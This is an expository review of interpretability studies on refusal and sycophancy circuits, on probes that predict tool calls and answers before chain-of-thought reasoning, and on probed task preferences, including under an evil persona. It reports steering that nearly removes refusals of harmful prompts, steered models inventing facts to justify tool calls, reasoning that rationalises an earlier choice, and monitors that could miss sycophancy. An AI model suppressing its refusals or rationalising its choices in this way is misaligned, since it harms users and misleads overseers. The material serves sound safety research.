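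Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions controlled safety refusals about equally well. A model is unlikely to rely on all of them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors in three ways for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, then traced each vector's effect through later layers. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. So tracing what happens after steering doesn't reveal which vector, if any, resembles the signal the model itself uses.

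Shih and colleagues give an even clearer example, using the puzzle in which a model tracks a hidden state. Because they knew where the model stored the state, they could compare a steering vector with a direct edit of the state. In one version of the puzzle, steering produced the intended next state 64% of the time and the direct edit 80% of the time. Although these results look similar, at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that held the state. A later layer might still have converted the rest into a change of state, but the steering vector itself clearly wasn't a copy of that change.

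*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a steering vector a "control handle" that may mix several concepts or exploit shortcuts the model doesn't normally use.

### Circuits before and after a direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into two parts, before and after a chosen direction. At the layer where they measured the direction, they calculated the projection of the activation onto it, which they call the coordinate. They then searched for two circuits:

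- A reconstruction circuit contains the earlier connections that form the coordinate.
- A transmission circuit contains the later connections that carry the effect of steering to the model's output.

A connection, or edge, is one component's contribution to the input of a later component. To find the important edges, the researchers compared a clean run of the model with a corrupted run in which they had changed something. They scored a circuit in two ways, where m is the quantity of interest, such as the coordinate or the preference for refusing:

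faithfulness = [m(only the circuit clean) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

necessity = [m(clean) − m(only the circuit corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose m is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. If keeping only the circuit clean gives 9, its faithfulness is 90%. If corrupting only the circuit lowers m to 2, its necessity is 80%. The researchers call a circuit faithful if its faithfulness is at least 85%.

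The main results for the two traits were:

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction circuit | 699 edges, 98.8% faithful | 14,656 edges, 77.1% faithful |
| Transmission circuit | 8,000 edges, 87.1% faithful | 2,998 edges, 91.6% faithful |
| Effect of the coordinate | Restoring it recovers 94.2% of the lost refusal signal | Replacing it removes 29.7% of the difference between instructions |

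### Refusal in Qwen

The reconstruction circuit for refusal contains only 0.27% of the available edges. To test whether the coordinate matters for refusing, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu corrupted a larger set, the 3,000 edges they had ranked as most important for forming it. They measured the log-odds of the model starting a refusal, where 0 means an even chance. On 64 harmful prompts, the average fell from 4.943 (a probability of about 99%) to −9.734 (a probability close to zero). Corrupting random sets of edges left the average almost unchanged.

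They then restored only the coordinate to its clean value, leaving everything else at that layer as it was. The log-odds rose to 4.099:

share recovered = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

The 95% confidence interval is 90.7% to 97.6%. Restoring one projection per token repaired nearly all the damage, even though each activation contains thousands of numbers.

Steering also depended on a fairly small part of the later layers, the transmission circuit. Steering away from refusal reduced the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the effect could pass only through this circuit, the rate was 9.4%, so most of the effect survived. When the researchers blocked the circuit, the model refused as often as it did without steering.

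Splitting the computation at this direction also made it easier to find a compact circuit. The researchers joined a reconstruction circuit to a later one, for a total of 10,699 edges, and compared the result with a circuit of the same size found by searching directly from input to output. With everything outside the circuit corrupted, the model refused 90.6% of harmful prompts using the joined circuit and 51.6% using the direct one. However, the whole activation at that layer linked the two halves, not just the coordinate along this direction.

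### Sycophancy in Qwen

For sycophancy, the researchers gave the model the same questions with instructions to be either sycophantic or not. They tested two directions, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations averaged over the response, like the persona vectors described earlier. The figures in the table are for the response direction.

Steering with the sycophancy direction reduced the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering only through the transmission circuit reduced it to 39.4. Judged by steering alone, sycophancy looks as simple as refusal, and its transmission circuit is even smaller.

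The earlier layers look different. The largest reconstruction circuit that the researchers tested for this direction had 14,656 edges and still fell short of 85% faithfulness. For the prompt direction, they needed 16,451 edges to reach that level. Corrupting 50 edges they identified lowered sycophancy from 80.2 to 45.9, while corrupting a random set lowered it only to 72.0. Yet those 50 edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate.

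To measure how much the coordinate contributes, the researchers took the model's activations under the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of them with values from the other instruction. They looked at how this changed the model's preference between two stored answers:

preference = average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer − the same average for the normal answer

The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, a difference of 0.397. Replacing only the coordinate lowered the preference to about 0.133, removing 29.7% of the difference. Replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the complete activation removed 80.8%. The remaining 19.2% presumably came through later layers, which can still take information directly from the instruction.

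The response direction is therefore part of how this model produces instructed sycophancy, but most of the effect depends on something else. A developer who monitored only this direction could miss a lot of sycophancy, even though steering along it works.

### What the choice of corruption leaves undecided

The contrast between 94.2% and 29.7% is less clear than it looks because the two experiments tested different things. For refusal, the researchers created the corrupted run by removing the refusal direction. The reconstruction circuit is therefore the set of edges that rebuilds the coordinate after that removal. These may not be the edges that form the coordinate when the model processes a harmful request, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge.

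The choice of corruption also makes the 94.2% less surprising. The researchers selected the edges for their effect on the coordinate and corrupted them using a run without the refusal direction, so much of the damage was bound to be in the coordinate. Restoring the coordinate should repair much of it, even if natural refusals also depend on other signals. The researchers also measured only how likely the model was to start refusing, not whether a complete response would be a refusal.

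The replacement test for sycophancy was harder to pass because a different instruction can change thousands of numbers at once, yet the coordinate had to account for the result by itself. For a fair comparison, the researchers could test refusal the same way, by giving a harmful request the coordinate of a closely matched harmless one. If the model then complied, this would be much stronger evidence that natural refusal relies on the direction.

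The replacement test covered only the response direction. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions, steering with the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%. The prompt direction might therefore have explained more than 29.7% of the difference in preference if the researchers had included it in the replacement test.

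The sizes of the reconstruction circuits are better evidence of a real difference between the traits, because in both cases the researchers corrupted the activations only along the chosen direction. The comparison still isn't exact, because they removed the refusal direction but replaced the value along the sycophancy direction. The results suggest that Qwen's refusals depend more on one direction than its sycophancy does, but they don't show how much more.

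### Agreeing without an instruction to agree

The instructions in these experiments asked for sycophancy, so it is also not quite a default. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave three models factual questions that the models answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user stated a mistaken opinion. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see where this restored the right answer.

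In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, several layers before the model's answer became fixed. A small set of attention heads, which are parts of the attention blocks, carried the opinion to the end of the prompt. Disabling them removed most sycophantic answers and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

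This is fairly direct evidence that the model normally uses these heads, because the researchers found them by comparing ordinary prompts, without a steering vector. Eight of the top 10 heads that carried the opinion were the same in a different set of questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreeing with a false claim and flattering the user as separate behaviours. An instruction to be sycophantic may trigger several of these tendencies at once, which could be one reason a single direction explained so little of the result.

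## Choices encoded before the reasoning is written

The commit-abstain margin measures a model's preference just before the first word of its reply. Before replying, reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, in which they work out what to do. If researchers can predict the decision from activations at the end of the prompt, before the chain of thought begins, the model may start with an inclination that its reasoning mostly follows.

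Before the model starts reasoning, its activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time the model receives it. If the model then makes the same choice in seven out of ten attempts, we can't predict which seven from those activations. At most, we can estimate how likely the model is to make that choice.

### Calling a tool or not

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for early inclinations in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and usually descriptions of tools the model could call, such as a weather service. The researchers recorded whether the model called one. Some prompts came from When2Call, a benchmark in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool will help. The others came from two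 parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where a tool can handle the request and one where none of the available tools fit.

The researchers trained separate linear probes at nine token positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. Before any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning it dipped, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at its end on more than 80% of prompts.

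The dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model became undecided. The end of the prompt is a natural place for a model to combine information about the whole request, whereas a token 5% of the way into the reasoning is usually mid-sentence, where the activations may have more to do with the next few words.

The 80% agreement is well above chance. If two unrelated predictions were each "tool" 60% of the time, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of prompts. The predicted choice still changed during the reasoning on up to one prompt in five, so the reasoning may affect the choice.

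AUROC scores above 0.95 also suggest that these benchmarks consist largely of prompts where the model would do the same thing nearly every time. If half the prompts led to a tool call 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, even a probe that knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.90, because some calls would come from prompts where a call was unlikely.

### Steering the early signal

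To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a difference in means between prompts that led to a tool call and prompts that didn't, using activations from just before the reasoning. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model ran. Across models and benchmarks, they report that 7% to 79% of decisions flipped. With reasoning turned on and the strongest steering, the rates were:

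| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped 0% of decisions, so the effect is not just general damage to the model, although one unrelated direction is a small sample.

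In one example, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no way to play music, and its reply told the user this. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

Two language model judges compared the reasoning with and without steering. On 58 When2Call prompts, steering made Qwen call a tool and both judges chose the same description of the change. For 53 of these, the description was that the steered model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises a decision instead of producing it.

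The steering experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the vector was active throughout the prompt and the reasoning. It could have biased every sentence towards a tool call, even if the model had made no earlier decision for the reasoning to justify. Steering also had less effect on Qwen when reasoning was turned off, flipping 18% to 29% of decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. If the vector only replaced one finished decision with another, we would not expect its effect to shrink without the reasoning. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would be a better test.

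### Answers formed before step-by-step reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. These are ordinary chat models, so the prompt told them to reason, ending with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the activations at that final colon and computed the difference between the mean for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it answered "no". They shuffled which answer was option A, so this direction had to predict the answer's meaning, not its letter. They used 500 questions per task to find the direction and another 500 to test it.

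| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

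Answers were hardest to predict in advance on the logic questions, where the researchers expected the models to work out the answer while reasoning. Gemma 2 9B was an exception. Its answers to logic questions were the easiest to predict, even though it gained the most from reasoning on them.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis for 50 correct answers per model and task. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, so reasoning could still change an answer that a model could give without it.

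Steering along the direction flipped answers more often than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. When steered towards "yes" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Strong random steering also flipped up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing would produce. As with the tool calls, steering continued throughout the response, including the final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have partly biased the choice of answer token. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could decode answers with some success but rarely change them by steering.

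### When the outcome is still open

If a model responds to the same prompt in different ways, there is no single decision to find beforehand. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested six behaviours: refusing, siding with a user who was in the wrong, following instructions hidden in a document, and choosing short-term rewards, wealth or self-preservation in multiple-choice questions. Each model responded to each prompt ten times.

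Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced mixed outcomes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave mixed responses to most prompts for all six behaviours. These figures leave out some prompts where more than one outcome is possible, because a behaviour with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten responses about 60% of the time.

To find out how that probability changes during a response, the researchers split each response into sentences and cut it off after each one. They had the model continue from that point ten times and counted the outcomes:

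future probability after sentence k = share of the ten continuations that show the behaviour

Suppose the model refuses in three of ten continuations after its fourth sentence and in nine of ten after its fifth. The fifth sentence, or something the model computed while writing it, probably led the model to refuse. The method takes a lot of compute, because a response of 40 sentences requires 400 continuations at ten per sentence.

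In one example, DeepSeek's responses to the same request began with either "Okay, so I need to" or "Alright, so I need to". The model complied in 7 of 10 continuations after the first opening and 4 of 10 after the second. Kortukov and colleagues use this to show that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. However, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the example illustrates the method well but isn't good evidence that the opening word changed the outcome.

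### Predicting a behaviour and detecting it

Resampling is too slow for monitoring a model in use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the future probability from a single set of activations. They recorded activations from a middle layer at the end of every sentence, using 100 prompts per behaviour for training and 100 others for testing. The probes' accuracy at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them.

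These percentages depend on how common each behaviour is. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its normal responses, so always predicting "unlikely" would be accurate most of the time. The size of the probes' errors is more informative. Their estimates were typically off by 0.1 to 0.3, and in every combination they were more accurate than always guessing the average. The scores also cover sentences from the whole response, including the final answer, so they don't measure what the probes could predict before the reasoning was written.

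The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on activations from final answers only. It was much worse than the earlier probe at predicting future behaviour from early sentences, caught up somewhat in the last third of the reasoning, and did about as well on the final answers. They explain this by distinguishing detection features, which respond to a behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which represent how likely the behaviour is to happen later.

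A probe trained on final answers that say "I can't help with that" can learn to detect only the wording of the refusal. Early in the reasoning, the probe has no such wording to detect, even if the model is very likely to refuse. The reasoning can also contain refusal wording without leading to a refusal, as when the model discusses refusing and then decides to help.

This matters for directions built from completed responses, such as persona vectors, which may be good for recognising a trait in text but poor for predicting it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's results on sycophancy fit this, since steering with the direction from the end of the prompt had a larger effect than steering with the one from the response. But Kortukov and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that the two kinds of feature are separate. A probe trained only on final answers might do badly on reasoning just because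 the two are different kinds of text.

The researchers also used their predictions to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one with the highest or lowest probability of the behaviour, as predicted by a more flexible, nonlinear probe. DeepSeek's rate of choosing short-term rewards rose from 46.2% to 88.9% when they kept the highest and fell to 5.1% when they kept the lowest. The probe's predictions evidently distinguished sentences that led to different outcomes, and the researchers did not have to edit the model's activations.

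### An inclination or the prompt?

A probe that predicts a decision before the reasoning is written may only be detecting features of the prompt, since the prompt is all the model has processed at that point. As with the probes for unanswerable questions, a high score is weak evidence of an early decision without a text-only baseline for comparison.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) sets out a framework for interpreting such probes. A choice doesn't reveal the process that led to it. Decoding a possible future from activations doesn't show that the model worked through that future, and failing to decode something doesn't show that it is absent.

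In Sion's first experiment, models chose actions in small symbolic worlds, and Sion used a probe to try to identify the path that would have followed from an action the model didn't choose. On 293 pairs of worlds, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used the text and the observed choice scored 0.195. In a follow-up, knowing which option the model chose could give away the answer by elimination. Sion then designed matched worlds that removed this shortcut, and accuracy was 0.521, where chance is 0.5 (p = 0.18). These experiments tested paths not taken, so they aren't direct evidence against probes that predict what a model is about to do, but those probes also need to be compared with baselines that use simpler information.

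Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, applied one to an actual decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. In the data, many of the moments that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue. A probe could score well just by recognising the source. The researchers therefore made comparisons within each type of scenario, chose the layer without using the test data, and trained a text-only classifier on word frequencies. They tested both the ordinary reasoning model and a version fine-tuned to decide immediately:

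| Version of Qwen3-8B | AUROC from text only | AUROC from activations before a response | AUROC from activations after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Decides immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

For the reasoning model, activations from before the reasoning predicted the decision barely better than the words of the prompt did. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and rose sharply only at the end, by which time the written reasoning may have revealed the decision. The result depends partly on the format, since in complete conversations, rather than short reconstructed ones, early activations did modestly better than the text baseline.

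The version that decides immediately shows that the probe can find a decision when one is present. But that version's next token is the decision, so the probe is close to reading the output itself. The reasoning model may also have had an early inclination that a linear probe at one token couldn't find. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that used attention predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers from its reasoning with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe.

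### Which readings survive the comparison

The probe for the immediate version of Qwen3-8B is the only decision probe discussed here that clearly beats a text-only classifier. The probe for the reasoning version roughly ties with it. The other studies didn't make this comparison, but some of their results make a text-only explanation more plausible than others do.

Differences between prompts could most easily explain the success of the tool-call probes. Esakkiraja and colleagues drew their BFCL prompts from one set in which a tool fits the request and another in which none does, so a probe might succeed by recognising which set a prompt came from. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, which a text classifier could easily detect. The "play baby Shark" prompt also shows that the volume control doesn't fit the request, although detecting this takes more than counting words.

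A probe might also detect whether the task needs a tool rather than whether the model will call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted this need before generation in six models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, although the models often called tools on tasks they could do alone. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Need and actual use differed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, and the directions that predicted them were nearly orthogonal in late layers at the last prompt token. A probe trained on actual calls can therefore detect something other than need, but a benchmark where need and calls usually coincide can't show which it detects.

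Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, removed much of this ambiguity by using only prompts for which no available tool was suitable and predicting when the model would call one anyway. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on, the AUROC was 0.609 before the reasoning and 0.789 at the end of it. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted the same model's choices with an AUROC above 0.90, which suggests that much of their signal may come from differences between requests that suited a tool and requests that didn't.

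The evidence is mixed, because the early AUROC was 0.609 in Qwen3-4B but between 0.93 and 0.99 in the other three sizes of Qwen3. The estimate for Qwen3-4B is also uncertain, because reasoning made mistaken calls very rare in that model. Ke and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model did the same thing in all eight attempts, which favours early predictions because it excludes prompts on which the outcome varied.

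The yes-or-no study is easier to defend. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the early direction predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A classifier that always gave the correct answer would have disagreed with the model on about a third of the questions, so the direction must also predict the model's mistakes. Those mistakes could still depend on simple features of the wording if, for example, the model tends to say "yes" to certain kinds of sentence. Training a text classifier on the model's own answers would test this.

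The prompt alone can't explain the results of the probes that estimate future behaviour, because these probes were used successfully to choose between sentences that followed the same prompt. They must have relied on some difference between those sentences, but that could have been the wording. If one candidate begins "I should refuse", a text classifier would also predict a refusal. The right baseline would be a text classifier given both the prompt and the reasoning so far.

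A probe that seems to detect the model's final choice during reasoning may also be detecting only the option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. They took activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, in responses that ended with the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time, while a probe trained on the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

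Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on multiple-choice exam questions. Its final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and was already readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option by letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. A probe that only computed the answer to the question would not make the same mistakes as the model. Han and colleagues couldn't determine why the pattern reversed, because the task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzles, and the earlier reasoning may still have hinted at the model's answer.

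## Which tasks a model prefers

A probe might also predict which of two tasks a model will choose. Models are fairly consistent in these choices. Gemma-3-27B, for example, favours maths problems and fiction, and avoids harmful requests. A preference here means only that a model reliably picks some tasks over others, whether or not this involves anything like wanting.

### From choices to utility scores

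In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then used the choices to calculate a score for each option, called its utility.

They assumed that the value of an option varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the option's utility. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

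P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

Suppose a model can write a poem, format a table or write a scam email, and each task has a variance of 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. The model picks the poem over the table 84% of the time, and the table over the email 93% of the time. Since Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(1.5) = 0.93, the poem's utility is 1 above the table's, and the table's is 1.5 above the email's. If we set the table's utility to 0, the poem's is 1 and the email's is −1.5. The zero point is arbitrary, so a negative utility doesn't mean that the model dislikes the task.

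These scores predict that the model will pick the poem over the email 99% of the time, which is Φ(2.5). If it did so only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three results. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model's choices are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of sets.

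### Predicting preferences from one prompt

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 6,000 tasks that the models then had to carry out, including real user queries, competition maths and harmful requests. They used Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. After computing each task's utility, they trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activation on a prompt containing only that task. They took the activation at or just after the token that ends the user's turn. Since the prompt contains only one task, the probe can't simply detect which of two options the model is about to pick. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

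The probe's predictions correlated strongly with utilities measured on other tasks. To see how the probe did on new topics, the researchers trained it on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

| Correlation with measured utility | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks on unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |

Unlike most of the studies of early decisions, this one included a strong text-only comparison. The researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat it, by a wider margin on unseen topics. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on a simpler encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with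 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations.

The earlier report also trained a probe on the activations of Gemma's base model, and this probe predicted the chat model's preferences with a correlation of 0.63. The base model had not been trained to favour these tasks, so some of the information that predicts a preference must be present before the model has that preference.

### Representing a task as good

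A model could represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. The same distinction applies to tasks. A probe could predict many of Gemma's preferences just by detecting maths, even if nothing in the model represented maths as good. Gilg and colleagues therefore set three tests for an evaluative representation:

1. Its readings match the model's preferences, even on new tasks and in new settings.
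2. If the model comes to favour a task more or less, the reading for that task moves the same way.
3. Adding it to the activations alters the model's choices.

The results on unseen topics are evidence for the first. To test the second, the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. On tasks about the subject mentioned, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The probe also followed the model's choices when the instructions conflicted, as when a model told to love maths and hate cheese got a maths problem about cheese.

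In a finer test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, making the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that detected only a task's topic would fail this test. But the edited sentence describes the character's tastes, so a reader could guess from it which task the character would choose. Running the text encoder on the same biographies would show how much of the result depends on the model's own evaluation.

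The vector may also represent something broader than preference, such as general approval, which would predict task choices too. In both models, the probe gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, with average gaps of about 1.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found a single axis for what is good and what is true.

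### Steering the choice

In the third test, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the vector to its tokens and 1% of the time when they subtracted it. Using random directions in place of the vector had no effect.

The changes were at most 6% of the average length of the residual stream, while the vectors that made models admit ignorance were at least about as long as the residual stream. The preference result is therefore less likely to depend on an unnaturally large change, although the natural differences between tasks could still be smaller than 6%. The shift in the earlier report was only about 17 percentage points, probably because the direction came from layer 31. In the later experiments, steering worked best at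 layer 23, although the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32.

Steering hardly worked in Qwen. The largest shift in a small trial was 6 percentage points, even though the probe was more accurate than in Gemma. Qwen activates only some of its components for each token, which may make it harder to steer with one vector.

Gemma's choices don't seem to depend on the preference vector either. When Gilg and colleagues removed this direction from the activations at every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions unexpectedly changed more choices. The researchers suggest the computation is spread over many directions, so Gemma can still choose without this one.

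Copying activations between prompts gave better evidence about how Gemma normally chooses, because the copied activations came from ordinary prompts and so had a natural size. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. This flipped 57% of choices, so the choice seems to be at least partly stored at that token before the reply begins. But the researchers copied the whole activation, so the result doesn't show that the preference vector carries the choice.

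### Preferences under an evil persona

To see whether the vector follows a change of character, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a reply that carried out each request. They then applied the probe at the end of the reply and subtracted the score for the harmless version from the score for the harmful one:

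| Harmful minus harmless | Preference probe | Text-encoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

As the Assistant, Gemma had much higher probe scores for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. Under the evil persona the order reversed, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on the Assistant's choices. The text encoder's score on the same conversations moved in the same direction but didn't change sign. The persona of an AI that believes it has experiences reduced the gap without reversing it.

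The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't change sign. The text encoder's scores could also reverse on other questions. When the model was instructed to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements switched order.

The researchers also tested whether the probe could predict the evil persona's choices among ordinary tasks. The persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a baseline probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences would do slightly worse than guessing. The actual probe's predictions had a weak correlation of 0.243 with the persona's utilities, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Probes transferred better than this baseline between every pair of the seven personas tested, including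 the Assistant.

The transfer was far from complete. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one assigned persona to the activations of another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing. The earlier report also tested a version of Damien Kross and found a correlation of −0.16 between the Assistant's probe and that persona's preferences. The two studies used different layers, token positions and sets of tasks, so the positive result may depend on some of these choices.

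### Whose preference the vector represents

Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a single agent with its own preferences underlies every character a model plays. If one did, probes trained on different personas might lean towards a common set of preferences, perhaps the Assistant's. But after the researchers accounted for the personas used in training and testing, the probes' predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than those of several other characters.

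The effect of steering also depended on the character. Adding the vector while the evil persona gave open-ended answers raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9, but the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector therefore doesn't represent a fixed set of values. In Gemma, it seems closer to "good according to the current character" than to "good according to the model". This account may be incomplete, since Claude's preference in the coin experiment affected text that it wrote as the user.

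Steering with the vector could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, even though its instructions ask for harmful ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the vector doesn't represent obedience to the persona prompt. If it simply increased obedience, Gemma should have favoured the harmful task whichever task they steered. The result doesn't rule out a narrower kind of obedience, though, because a vector that represents "this is the task I am supposed to choose" would also make Gemma pick the steered task.

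Their other replies are stronger. They trained the probe without any persona prompt, so it had no such instructions to learn from. They also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a character trained into the weights, and the ordinary model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters. For a version trained to hide malice in its advice, the probe correlated at 0.25 with the character's preferences, while the ordinary model's preferences correlated at −0.14. A similar test in Qwen failed, with the Assistant's probe correlating at −0.10 with the preferences of a version trained to be a sadist. Characters trained into the weights may therefore use partly different representations from characters set by a prompt.

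A third possibility is that the model represents a thing as good for whoever is choosing. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied this with a vector for valence, the positive or negative quality of a state. They had models write short passages about visiting two meaningless "zones", then had the models process the same text again with the vector added during the passages about one zone. They then switched off the steering and asked which zone the model would continue in. Five of seven models reliably favoured the zone with the more positive steering, although the text was the same in every condition.

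The effect on the model's choice was about as large when the passages described visits by a woman called Maya. Steering also changed the model's prediction of which zone a man who had visited neither would choose. The vector seems to have made the model treat the zone itself as good, regardless of who had enjoyed it. This result can't be applied directly to the preference vector, because Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a reliable effect.

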